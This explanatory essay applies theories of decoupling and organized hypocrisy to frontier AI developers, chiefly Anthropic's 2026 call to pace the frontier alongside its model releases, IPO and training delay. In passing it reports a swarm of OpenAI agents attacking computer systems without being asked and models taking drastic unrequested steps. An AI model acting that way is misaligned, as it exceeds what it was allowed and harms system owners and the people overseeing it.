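# Organized hypocrisy and decoupling: the gap between what AI companies say and what they do

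## The conflicting demands on companies that build frontier AI

Organized hypocrisy and decoupling are terms from organization theory for a gap between what an organization says and what it does. Scholars developed both ideas by studying public bodies and firms, well before the current AI industry existed. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are now a conspicuous example, because their leaders warn the public about the technology while continuing to build it.

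On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on his own industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do a good part of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of agents run by the rival company OpenAI had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as "our first release since we called for pacing the frontier" and as "the new leading model".

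The two events conflict less than they first seem to. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders check, and he had written that this pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Outside evaluators, including the research organization METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic reported that it scored better than any earlier model on the company's audit of model behavior. Ten days is also far too short to train such a model, so most of the work must predate the essay. Still, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that early testers had Opus 5.5 audit and fix a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, a job that took its predecessor more than 20. Someone who had read the essay as a plea for slower progress could fairly wonder how it fits with the release.

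That puzzle raises the questions of what explains the pairing and whether it deserves blame. People use the word "hypocrisy" in answering both, which causes a lot of confusion. *Organized hypocrisy*, a term from the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson, describes an organization that responds to conflicting demands by letting its talk, decisions and actions differ, and it implies no blame. *Moral hypocrisy* is the fault we blame a person or group for when they profess a norm insincerely or without taking it seriously.

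Anthropic's critics often make the moral charge that the company is insincere. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a columnist counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, under a headline to the effect that readers may not want to believe in that purpose. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some people read the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the sale. Evidence of a gap between words and conduct does not settle whether a company is sincere, because a company can fail to do what it sincerely intends, or follow a norm it does not care about as long as doing so requires no sacrifice.

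A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Racing* means developing and releasing more capable models at least as fast as rivals do. A company that would rather go slower but matches every competitor's release to avoid falling behind is also racing.

Amodei uses "race" in another sense when he speaks of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In a November sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denied that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the two races can be separated. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top, and that this draws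 other companies into both races.

Frontier developers commonly publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Opus 5.5 went through this procedure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company treats it as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones. Anthropic therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

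### What each constituency asks for

A developer of this kind needs *legitimacy*, the general belief that an organization acts properly, to keep its support. It can lose legitimacy through a competitor's accident. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, and so hurt its business even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

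An organization has to win legitimacy from its *constituencies*, the groups whose support it needs. Customers are the plainest example. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Each constituency can withhold something, whether money, labor, permission or trust, and each wants something different in return for providing it.

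Investors want growth. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. Its revenue for the nine months to the end of September was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the infrastructure around it, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

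Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or roughly $68 billion a year at that rate, which is a little less than the amount that falls due. The whole commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at the same rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can pay next year's bills, but it can't afford to stay its current size for long.

Investors have little formal power over Anthropic. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote, a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders can outvote neither. Investors' influence comes from the share price and the terms on which the company can raise money again. Amodei seems to have felt a need to address their influence on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times'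 *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that capability might outpace safety.

According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei had said in September that companies must pursue this process, known as recursive self-improvement, "very carefully, if at all". The two views are compatible, but an investor who believes the prospectus has a reason to want the process to go quickly.

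Customers want better models and lower prices. They pay Anthropic mostly by use, so they can cut their spending at any time, and the company acknowledged in its prospectus that some large customers might. In a testimonial to Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Clio said he had let Opus 5.5 work unattended overnight on six of his firm's code repositories, and that it had stayed on the task for more than 18 hours. In another, a Deloitte executive reported that the model at its lowest effort setting caught 72% of the known bugs in his firm's code reviews, against 56% for the previous model at high effort. Testimonials are weak evidence of how good the model is, but they show what the company thinks will sell. Hours of unattended work is also close to a danger Anthropic lists in its prospectus, that systems could take harmful actions at scale "without human intervention".

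Safeguards can make a model less useful to customers. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, and organizations whose biological research the safeguards impede have to apply for access. Anthropic says in the system card that it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the safeguards while it works on reducing false alarms. A false alarm means that an honest customer is refused. Customers do want other kinds of safety, such as a model that does not take drastic steps nobody asked for, and Anthropic says Opus 5.5 has improved in this respect.

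Employees are harder to assign to one side, because the same people want safety and success. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Alberto also credits the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and his post on social media, with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream. But employees own shares, and those who are not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. A long pause would therefore cost many of them money, though nothing suggests that this makes their concern for safety insincere.

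Government officials want both national advantage and public safety, but they weigh the two differently. President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over agreements on military use. Yet Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. Developers in the United States have to deal with all of these demands, and with those of the states, which have so far led on regulation.

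Safety researchers and some of the public want restraint, though they disagree about how much. Some would be satisfied with independent testing and waiting periods, while others want the most powerful systems never to be built. AI safety experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that even Amodei's November legislative proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A coalition of advocacy organizations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Lawsuits and campaigns come from people who already care strongly about the issue, so they are a poor guide to what the wider public would accept. But they can damage a company's legitimacy, which makes them hard to ignore.

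### Two demands and one start date

Many of these demands are compatible much of the time. Better protection against model theft, for instance, should please both investors and safety researchers. The demands conflict when a decision can fully satisfy only one of them, and a clear example is the decision about when to start training the next model.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its makers intend. No security incident had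 forced the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Delaying training by six weeks gives up about half of that lead unless the rival also waits. Investors who want the company to stay ahead and customers who want the next model are best served by starting training as soon as possible, while those who want restraint are best served by starting later, after more safety work. The company can compromise on a date in between, as a six-week delay presumably does, but no date fully meets both demands.

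Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which draws on CNBC, gives the day's gain as 5%. Shareholders may have thought that a delay now would make harsher regulation less likely, or the shares may have been recovering after dipping below the $83 offer price the week before. One day's trading is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Even shareholders who welcome a delay that does the company little harm could object to one that lets OpenAI overtake it.

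Amodei's more serious answer is coordination. He argued in September that if every frontier developer slowed down together, they could do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This seems right about competition, because what a company loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do. But coordination would not help customers who want the better model now, or satisfy people who want no such model at all. No such arrangement was in place when Anthropic chose its date.

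In his November essay Amodei conceded a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He wrote that a company in the lead has more power to pull others toward good practice, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He added that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. Both could find support in what Anthropic did that November, when it held back the training of its next model but released two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

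## Decoupling: formal policy separated from daily work

Sociologists call the separation of formal policy from daily work *decoupling*. A company can adopt a written policy to satisfy people who want restraint while its engineers keep working in the way that suits customers and investors. The policy and the work vary independently, so someone who has read the policy still knows little about the work. A training date leaves less room for this, because a training run has to start on a particular day, and Anthropic could not pick one that pleased everyone.

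Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*, drawing on their research in American schools. An organization's *formal structure* is the blueprint of its departments, posts and programs, and of the goals and policies that link them. The usual explanation for the spread of such blueprints, which went back to the sociologist Max Weber, was that they are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. This only makes sense if people follow the blueprint, but researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to coordinate much.

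Meyer and Rowan offered legitimacy as an alternative explanation. Societies develop shared ideas about how a proper organization pursues a given purpose, and these ideas supply ready-made parts, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas rationalized myths. The ideas are rationalized because they treat a social purpose as a technical matter with a correct procedure, and they are myths because people take that procedure for granted without checking its results, though it may work well.

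When an organization adopts the structures expected of it, employees and governments trust it more readily, it can borrow more easily, and it is less open to charges of negligence. "No Smoking" signs protect an organization from such a charge whether or not anyone enforces them. A company may commission economic analyses that no one reads or believes, and if its plan then fails, the managers can use them to show investors that they decided prudently. According to Proposition 3 of the article, socially approved structures increase an organization's legitimacy, resources and chances of survival, regardless of how efficient it is.

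The approved structures conflict with efficient work because they are too general to fit each situation. A curriculum that the government requires may not suit the students in a particular class. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains prestige and perhaps grants, but gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. The structures also conflict with one another because they come from different parts of society. For example, everyone from the various governments down to the individual teacher may claim to decide what a school teaches.

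### Four poor solutions and a stable one

Meyer and Rowan consider several ways out of these conflicts and think each inferior. An organization can resist the outside requirements and present itself as simply efficient, but it may be unable to prove its efficiency, and it loses the support that conformity would have brought. It can conform rigidly and cut off its outside relations, but staff and outsiders expect the approved procedures to work, and may become disillusioned when practical problems arise. It can also cynically admit that its structure does not fit its work, but this destroys the legitimacy the structure was meant to provide.

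The remaining option is to promise reform, but an organization that places its proper structure in the future makes its current structure look illegitimate. Amodei's September essay was partly a promise of this kind. Anyone he persuades that AI companies need more time and more outside checking has a reason to distrust how those companies release models now. When he later admitted a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, he was conceding that the strategy has a downside. This differs from the cynical option, which would be to say that the company's safety policy does not fit its work.

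The lasting solution is to let formal structure and daily work differ. In Proposition 4, Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations which depend on proper form decouple the elements of their structure from their activities and from each other, because close control would expose the conflicts and cost them legitimacy. Their main examples are hospitals and schools. A hospital that promises to treat patients can do so whatever happens to them, but if it promised to cure them, anyone could count the failures. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Managers leave the work to professionals, and staff solve practical problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules.

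Decoupling has advantages. A teacher can adapt her lessons to her class while the official curriculum stays as the authorities want it. The school avoids a fight over who is in charge, and it can draw support from groups that would quarrel if they had to settle that question. If this account is right, organizations in the same industry should look similar on paper but may differ a good deal in practice, which researchers can check.

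If no one measures the results, people have to take them on trust. Meyer and Rowan therefore propose (Proposition 5) that the more an organization derives its structure from these myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith to its own members and to outsiders. Colleagues avoid prying and overlook anomalies. Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraudulent, because people who commit themselves in public also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

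Inspection threatens this trust because inspectors verify good faith instead of assuming it. According to Proposition 6, such organizations therefore try to minimize inspection and evaluation by both their own managers and outsiders. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, partly because this is more stable than checking. When the American federal government evaluated social programs, it usually chose ones it only partly controlled rather than its own.

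Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) give a harsher reading of the same theory in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the later research. They describe decoupling as a conscious disconnect, and say that organizations which do it must avoid close inspection "or else they are exposed as frauds". In the original version, most people inside the organization could sincerely believe that the structure works, because the arrangement keeps them from finding out, whereas in the harsher one somebody knows that it doesn't. The difference matters a lot for anyone who wants to infer deception from a gap between policy and practice, and the theory alone can't settle which account is right.

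### Where an AI developer falls

Meyer and Rowan expect some organizations to decouple more than others, and they place organizations along a continuum. Producers at one end use routine methods to make things that buyers can easily judge. They succeed by being efficient, so they inspect their work closely and keep structure and activity aligned. Organizations at the other end, such as schools, use varied methods and produce results that are hard to appraise. They survive because people have confidence in their form.

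Car makers fall somewhere between the two. They are partly protected because roads, fuels and transport systems make cars a virtual necessity. But a customer or a government can still inspect each car for defects, which are much harder to show in a high school graduate's education.

Customers seem able to judge only part of what a frontier AI developer does. They can try a model on their own work, as Deloitte did when it compared how many known bugs two models caught. Because they pay mostly by use, a developer whose plans for improving its models had no effect on the models would soon lose customers to a rival. Safety is harder to measure, at least when it means avoiding a catastrophe, because customers can't test for that by using the product. A year without a disaster could be the result of good safeguards, or of poor safeguards and some luck.

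The theory predicts that daily work at AI companies will be tightly coupled to capability goals and loosely coupled to safety policies. When a developer sets a target for how well its next model writes software, the training, staffing and budget should follow. A published safety policy should have a weaker connection to what engineers do on an ordinary day. This is only a prediction, and a company's position on the continuum is not evidence that it ignores its policies.

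The prediction also stretches the theory a little, because Meyer and Rowan ranked whole organizations, not the parts of one company. But they wrote that firms in competitive markets set up units whose connection to production is obscure. They gave safety departments as an example of units that organizations value by outside standards, whether or not those units measurably add to output.

The likelihood of decoupling also varies across kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a model takes drastic steps that nobody asked for, and honest customers notice when a safeguard blocks their requests. A developer has a commercial reason to track both problems, so the theory gives little reason to expect decoupling in these cases. Loose coupling is more likely where success means that a rare disaster did not happen, or where a safeguard mostly protects people who are not customers, such as the potential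 victims of a biological weapon.

Positions on the continuum can change. American schools once provided specific training judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later provided vaguer services judged by certification. AI safety could move in the opposite direction as tests improve. Powerful companies also help write the standards they are judged by, as car makers did when they tried to influence the legal definition of a satisfactory car. A developer that lobbies over what counts as an adequate safety framework is doing something similar, and its motives may well be mixed.

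Proposition 6 looks like a poor fit for Anthropic, which let METR and other outsiders test Opus 5.5 before its release and whose chief executive has asked for more outside checking. A defender of the theory could reply that, as Meyer and Rowan say, organizations also turn inspection into a ceremony. But if refusing inspection and welcoming it both support the theory, it is hard to see what evidence could contradict it. A better test is what happens after a bad result. The inspection is more than a ceremony if evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes and those findings sometimes delay a release.

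### Companies that announced and did not act

Decoupling is hard to measure because a researcher has to observe what a company does as well as what its policy says. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) got around this by studying policies that leave a financial record when a company carries them out. They used data on more than 400 corporations over ten years to study long-term incentive plans, which reward top managers only if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. Investors wanted these plans because they tie managers' pay to results, but chief executives had a reason to dislike them because they make pay less certain.

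An earlier study by the same researchers found that many firms announced a plan and then made no grants under it, or only trivial ones. This was more common where the chief executive had more influence than the board over pay. The 1998 study found that the stock market reacted favorably even to plans that firms did not implement. Adopting a plan without using it also relieved the pressure for more substantial change, making a firm less likely to introduce other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

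Westphal and Zajac argue that investors fell for this because each one has to guess how the others will respond, and goes by how the market responded to similar news before. They do not assume that investors knew how often firms left their plans unused. If the effect depends on that ignorance, it could fade once people learn to check.

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied share buybacks at large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In a buyback program, the board authorizes the company to buy a stated number of its own shares. Investors tend to welcome this as a sign of confidence and a way of returning cash. But the program sets no exact date, so management can buy a small fraction of the shares, or none, and keep control of the cash.

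Firms were more likely to leave their programs unexecuted when top executives had power over the board. This was also more likely when powerful people in the firm had reason to know, from experience or social ties, that decoupling was possible. Executives can apparently learn decoupling from one another or from having got away with it before.

Both studies suggest that outside pressure alone is not enough to cause decoupling, because firms under similar pressure responded differently depending on who held power inside. The evidence is observational, though, so something else about firms with strong chief executives could explain part of the pattern. A firm may also have meant to buy the shares and then needed the money, so an unexecuted buyback is not quite a broken promise.

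It is unclear how the finding about boards applies to Anthropic. In these studies, executives were evading shareholders' demands, and independent directors defended the shareholders' interests. Anthropic's public shareholders have little formal power, and the safety policy may cost them money. If the finding does apply, much depends on whether the directors elected by the separate trust would enforce the policy against the company's leaders when doing so was expensive.

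### Faking it and muddling through

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, doubted that decoupling always serves someone at the top. They compared 17 multinational companies in seven industries, using pairs and triads of companies that were similar in industry, size and geographic spread but differed in how far they carried out their social responsibility policies. They drew on 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions.

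On paper the companies were nearly identical. All of them mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethical codes, and reported on their social and environmental performance. Sixteen of the seventeen had joined the United Nations Global Compact, under which companies agree to a list of responsible practices. The one that had not joined was among the best at implementation. Crilly and colleagues judged practice by whether the policy affected the company's targets, appraisals of managers, strategic decisions and operations. Seven companies implemented their policies consistently, five did so partly, and five did little. This variation fits Proposition 4, although the researchers had deliberately picked companies that differed.

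They then compared which combinations of conditions went with which outcome, and found two routes to decoupling. Three companies were "faking it". They worked in industries where outsiders could not easily see what went on, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk and disagreed about what it required. Interviewees were often frank about this. One executive called his company's approach "opportunistic" and said the company had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its internal behavior. In all three companies, the social responsibility unit was part of communications or corporate relations.

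Another three companies were "muddling through". Outsiders disagreed about what these companies owed society, and so did their own managers, which left local managers to interpret the policy as they saw fit. The researchers found little evidence that headquarters meant to deceive anyone. A campaigner who had visited one technology company's factories in China said even the headquarters staff did not have enough information about conditions there.

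The companies that implemented their policies did so for one of two reasons. In some, managers saw a business opportunity in it, even though they could have hidden a failure to act. When companies can easily hide what they do, outsiders are wary of all of them, so a company that wants their cooperation has to earn it. For example, two food companies could both easily have concealed their practices, but one saw an opportunity and implemented its policy, while the other mainly saw risk and did not. Other companies implemented their policies because their managers agreed on what the company's responsibilities were.

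These results rest on few companies. The two routes to decoupling score 0.58 out of 1 for how much of the decoupling they account for, so a good deal remains unexplained. Crilly and colleagues say that establishing whether the patterns are causal would take experiments or data over time. Agreement among managers also does not always help. At one mining or energy extraction company, the managers agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and put few resources into the policy.

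Still, the study shows that a gap between policy and practice can arise without a plan to deceive, so such a gap is not necessarily a lie. A frontier AI developer could have both kinds of gap. Its constituencies disagree about what it should do, and if its managers disagree too, muddling through becomes more likely. Outsiders cannot easily observe much of its safety work, and if managers regard that work mainly as protection against risk, faking it becomes more likely. The safety team's place in the organization is one clue, since a team that reports to the communications department is more worrying than one that can delay a release.

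Decoupling can also end. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country where formal policy and practice diverged and later converged. He linked the change to who worked there and what they believed. A study of one agency cannot establish how common this is.

### Whether outside scrutiny helps

If companies fake it because they can hide what they do, more scrutiny ought to help. Evidence from the 17 multinationals gives this some support. The three companies that were faking it all worked in industries where practice was comparatively easy to conceal, while the three that were muddling through worked in chemicals or high technology, where outsiders knew the most. Chemical companies' emissions data, for example, are public. A company has less to gain from pretending when outsiders can see what it does, but its managers may still disagree,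 and staff at a distant factory may still not know how to apply a policy.

The sample cannot show whether decoupling is rarer overall in open industries, because Crilly and colleagues chose companies so that each industry had at least one that implemented its policy and one that did not. *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* (Brandtner, 2021) tested the effect of accountability more directly, among nonprofit organizations in a large American metropolitan area. Brandtner compared a survey of their management practices with what they wrote about management on their websites, about five million words in total.

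Professionalism and evaluation kept organizations from embellishing what they said, but ratings led them to play down management practices they actually had. Inconsistencies between what organizations said and did were still frequent overall. Brandtner learned about practice from a survey, so he was comparing what organizations told the public with what they told a researcher, and some may have embellished both.

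The kind of scrutiny probably matters more than the amount. A public ranking of AI companies' safety frameworks would mostly reward good documents, because documents are what outsiders can read. Evaluators who could examine training runs and release decisions would be more likely to find out whether a company had followed its framework, provided the company did not choose what they saw. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigning may lead executives to concentrate on reducing risk, so that they obey the letter of the rules and spend money on politics instead of changing how the company works. An inspector who checks only for compliance will also miss *means–ends decoupling*, in which a company carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose.

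## Organized hypocrisy: Brunsson on talk, decisions and action

Meyer and Rowan's typical organization adopts the policies society expects and then gets on with its work. This becomes harder when those expectations conflict, because a policy has to take some position even if nobody follows it. Nils Brunsson built his theory around this problem, setting it out in an article, *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), and at greater length in a book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989).

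According to Brunsson, an organization can win outside support in two ways. It can act, which for him means producing something that takes the coordinated work of many people, such as a car or a new town district. It can also reflect the norms of the people it depends on. When those people disagree, the organization has to reflect their disagreement, which requires nearly the opposite of what action requires.

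An organization needs unity to act, so it recruits people who share its goals and uses plans, strategies and policy statements to keep them in agreement. It also does better when managers consider only one or two options, dwell on the benefits of the one they favor, and adjust their goals to fit it. This looks poor by textbook standards, and Brunsson calls it irrational but useful, because doubt weakens people's commitment. But it also makes people enthusiastic, and enthusiastic people are slower to notice that something needs to change.

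An organization that reflects conflicting norms needs open conflict instead. It recruits people because they disagree, as when rival parties send members to a town council or a union appoints directors to a company's board. It benefits from discussing problems rather than solutions, since any solution will disappoint someone. Problems that nobody can solve, such as crime or drug abuse, are especially attractive because people can discuss them endlessly and nobody can insist on an answer. Careful analysis serves the same purpose, because each side can state its case in a list of objectives, alternatives and drawbacks. Brunsson calls these processes depressive because they show people that much is wrong and that they can do little about it.

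Most organizations have to both represent conflicting views and act. A local government must represent its residents' quarrels and also run the town, and Brunsson considers this a dilemma that organizations can handle but not solve. A frontier AI developer seems to be in a similar position. Training a large model takes commitment that doubt undermines, but safety researchers and part of the public want the company to express doubt openly.

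A company can sometimes avoid the dilemma by choosing whom it depends on, or by persuading people to expect less of it. Brunsson gives the example of industrial firms that insist profit should be their only goal. Anthropic did the reverse when it put a public purpose in its prospectus. This attracts people who care about that purpose but also exposes the company to their demands.

Brunsson expected more companies to take on conflicting demands, partly because they were coming to depend less on markets and more on the state, which is itself full of them. He also thought doing so would help companies survive. Universities, churches and states are good at reflecting disagreement and have lasted for centuries, while traditional industrial companies have on average been short-lived. This comparison is weak, because states and churches have other advantages, such as the power to tax or the loyalty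 of believers.

### The school and the town hall

Brunsson's main example of hypocrisy comes from Runtown, a Swedish local government he studied over eight years. Voters wanted many large investments, but the town could afford only one.

Before an election, the town's leading politicians drew up a priority list of 44 investments and put a new school at the top. During the campaign they said the town would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians made a new list that ranked the school next to last and a project they had formally approved before the election last. A month later they adopted a budget that left out both projects and included four others, two from near the top of the new list and two from near the bottom. Over the following year the town carried out one project, a new town hall.

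Brunsson sees this as a kind of success. In less than a year, a town with money for one investment had managed to support a great many, some by talk, some by decisions and one by building it. Contradictory products are expensive for an organization to make, but contradictory statements cost very little. An organization can therefore follow one group's norms in its talk, another's in its decisions and a third's in its actions, which he calls organized hypocrisy. He does not report how the voters who had wanted the school reacted, so the case shows how a town can support many investments but not how well this works.

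He cites a similar finding by his co-author Rombach, who studied Swedish municipalities that faced demands to provide more services without collecting more tax. The municipalities discussed ways to become more efficient, but Rombach found that they carried out none of them, and both services and taxes went up.

The pattern also occurs outside local government. In a German article, Christian (2022) applies the theory to how international organizations handle contradictory demands. One of his examples is the World Bank, which has to show zero tolerance for corruption while lending to countries where corruption is deeply rooted in the state.

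Organized hypocrisy can occur even when every member of the organization is consistent. In a budget process, some people argue for spending and others try to limit it, and the budget is a compromise between them. Afterwards, those who argued for spending sometimes do more with the budgeted money, and sometimes fail to spend all of it. The organization has said, decided and done different things, though each person may have held one view throughout. Similarly, a safety researcher who drafts an AI company's public warning and an engineer who works on its next model can both be sincere. But the same Runtown politicians ranked the school first and then next to last, so the theory is not evidence that the people involved are sincere.

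### Four ways to keep politics apart from action

Brunsson describes four ways in which local governments keep politics, meaning the display of conflict, from interfering with action, such as building a town hall. An AI company could plausibly use each of them, though Brunsson did not study AI companies and the AI examples that follow are only illustrations.

An organization can separate politics and action over time, by quarreling in some periods and acting in others. Runtown went through this cycle a couple of times in the 1970s. In the quarrelsome periods it carried out almost nothing, and sometimes decided both to construct a building and not to construct it. Members grew frustrated with the paralysis, and the town entered a period of agreement and got things done. Then the politicians grew frustrated again, because they had too few chances to show where they disagreed. An AI company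 might likewise hold a long, open debate about whether to train a more powerful model, and expect everyone to stop arguing once training starts.

It can also separate them by issue. Swedish local governments argue freely about taxes and welfare payments, because a majority vote can settle these and the decision is easy to carry out. They try to reach agreement on city planning, which needs many people to cooperate. Runtown put off its expansion for seven years because the direction the majority favored kept changing. Work began only when almost everyone agreed. An AI company might let its staff disagree in public about proposed legislation, because the disagreement doesn't delay its projects, but settle its plans for new data centers quietly.

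Organizations also behave differently toward different parts of their environment. When Swedish local governments negotiate with industrial companies, they set up special committees that meet in private and hide the usual party conflicts. They also present a united position to organized protesters. They show voters more of their inconsistency, especially just before an election, and Runtown's campaign promises about the school fit this pattern. An AI company might present a single position in contract talks with a large customer, while its executives express both excitement and dread in interviews.

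Finally, an organization can assign politics and action to different subunits. The council of a Swedish town debates in public, while the town's executive and its committees meet behind closed doors and try to agree. Some Runtown politicians voted for certain decisions in the executive and against the same decisions in the council, because they felt the council existed to display conflict. An AI company might have one team that publishes warnings about powerful AI and another that releases it. If the first team has no say over releases, its warnings need not delay them.

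### Decisions before action, and after it

These separations are harder to maintain when people demand that decisions and actions agree. Voters may hold politicians responsible for what the administration does, and politicians may want their decisions carried out. The political and administrative units then have to deal with each other, and Brunsson distinguishes two ways they do this, depending on which unit takes the initiative.

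In *implementation*, the political unit makes a decision and the administration is supposed to carry it out. In *legitimation*, the administration has already taken an action, or wants to, and persuades the politicians to make a decision that describes it. The meeting minutes could look the same in both cases.

Implementation gives politicians plenty to debate, but the action often doesn't happen, because administrators who dislike a decision can resist it effectively. Legitimation gives politicians less to argue about, since everyone knows from the start which action the decision should describe, but the people who must carry out the action already want to do it. Brunsson therefore expects organizations to use legitimation for important actions that are hard to start and control. He expects them to use implementation for simple actions such as paying out money, for unimportant actions, and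 for actions they don't want to happen.

Researchers who find a decision that nobody carried out tend to ask what went wrong. Brunsson suggests that the politicians who made it often mind less, because making the decision already gave them much of what they needed. His account also makes it less reassuring when words and actions match. Suppose an AI company's engineers build certain safeguards into a model, and the company then adopts a policy that requires them. The company complies perfectly, but the policy has not changed what anyone did. To tell whether the policy has any effect, an outsider would have to find out when the engineers decided on the safeguards, and whether the policy has ever made them do something they had not already planned.

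### Compensation

In the theory described so far, talk and action can point in different directions. Brunsson later made the stronger claim that talk in one direction makes action in the other easier.

Brunsson hints at this in his 1986 article. He notes that a liberal government, which took office in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule, carried out the most extensive nationalization of Swedish industry. Socialist governments, in turn, often seem to find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages. His tentative explanation is that a government can do more in one direction if its ideology points in the other. But a government of any party might take over failing firms in a recession, so the nationalization example does not establish much.

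In the introduction to the second edition of his book, in a passage Christian quotes, Brunsson writes that talk and decisions still have a causal relation to action when there is hypocrisy, but that "the causality is the reverse". Talk and decisions in one direction compensate for actions in the opposite direction, and vice versa. He repeated this in 2003. In 2007, according to *Timely Hypocrisy* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020), he added that talk in favor of something makes the organization less likely to do it.

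Brunsson argues that talk partly satisfies the people who wanted action, so they press less hard and the organization is freer to serve someone else. His example is a council for gender equality. Once the council exists, everyone feels assured that someone is dealing with the issue, and the organization can postpone action. Christensen and colleagues cite the oil company BP, whose 2001 "Beyond Petroleum" campaign let it endorse sustainability while keeping its focus on fossil fuels.

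Christian takes another case from the political scientist Michael Lipson. United Nations peacekeepers profess the principles of consent, impartiality and not using force, which gains them access to conflict zones where some missions then use force. The principles satisfy those who want the UN to be legitimate, and the force satisfies those who want it to be effective. If this is right, those missions could not have used force without the talk that contradicted it. Lipson calls this link *counter-coupling*. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* (2017) introduced the term *reverse coupling* for actions that counteract ambitious managerial talk and thereby compensate for it. "Decoupling" would be misleading here, because decoupled things do not affect each other.

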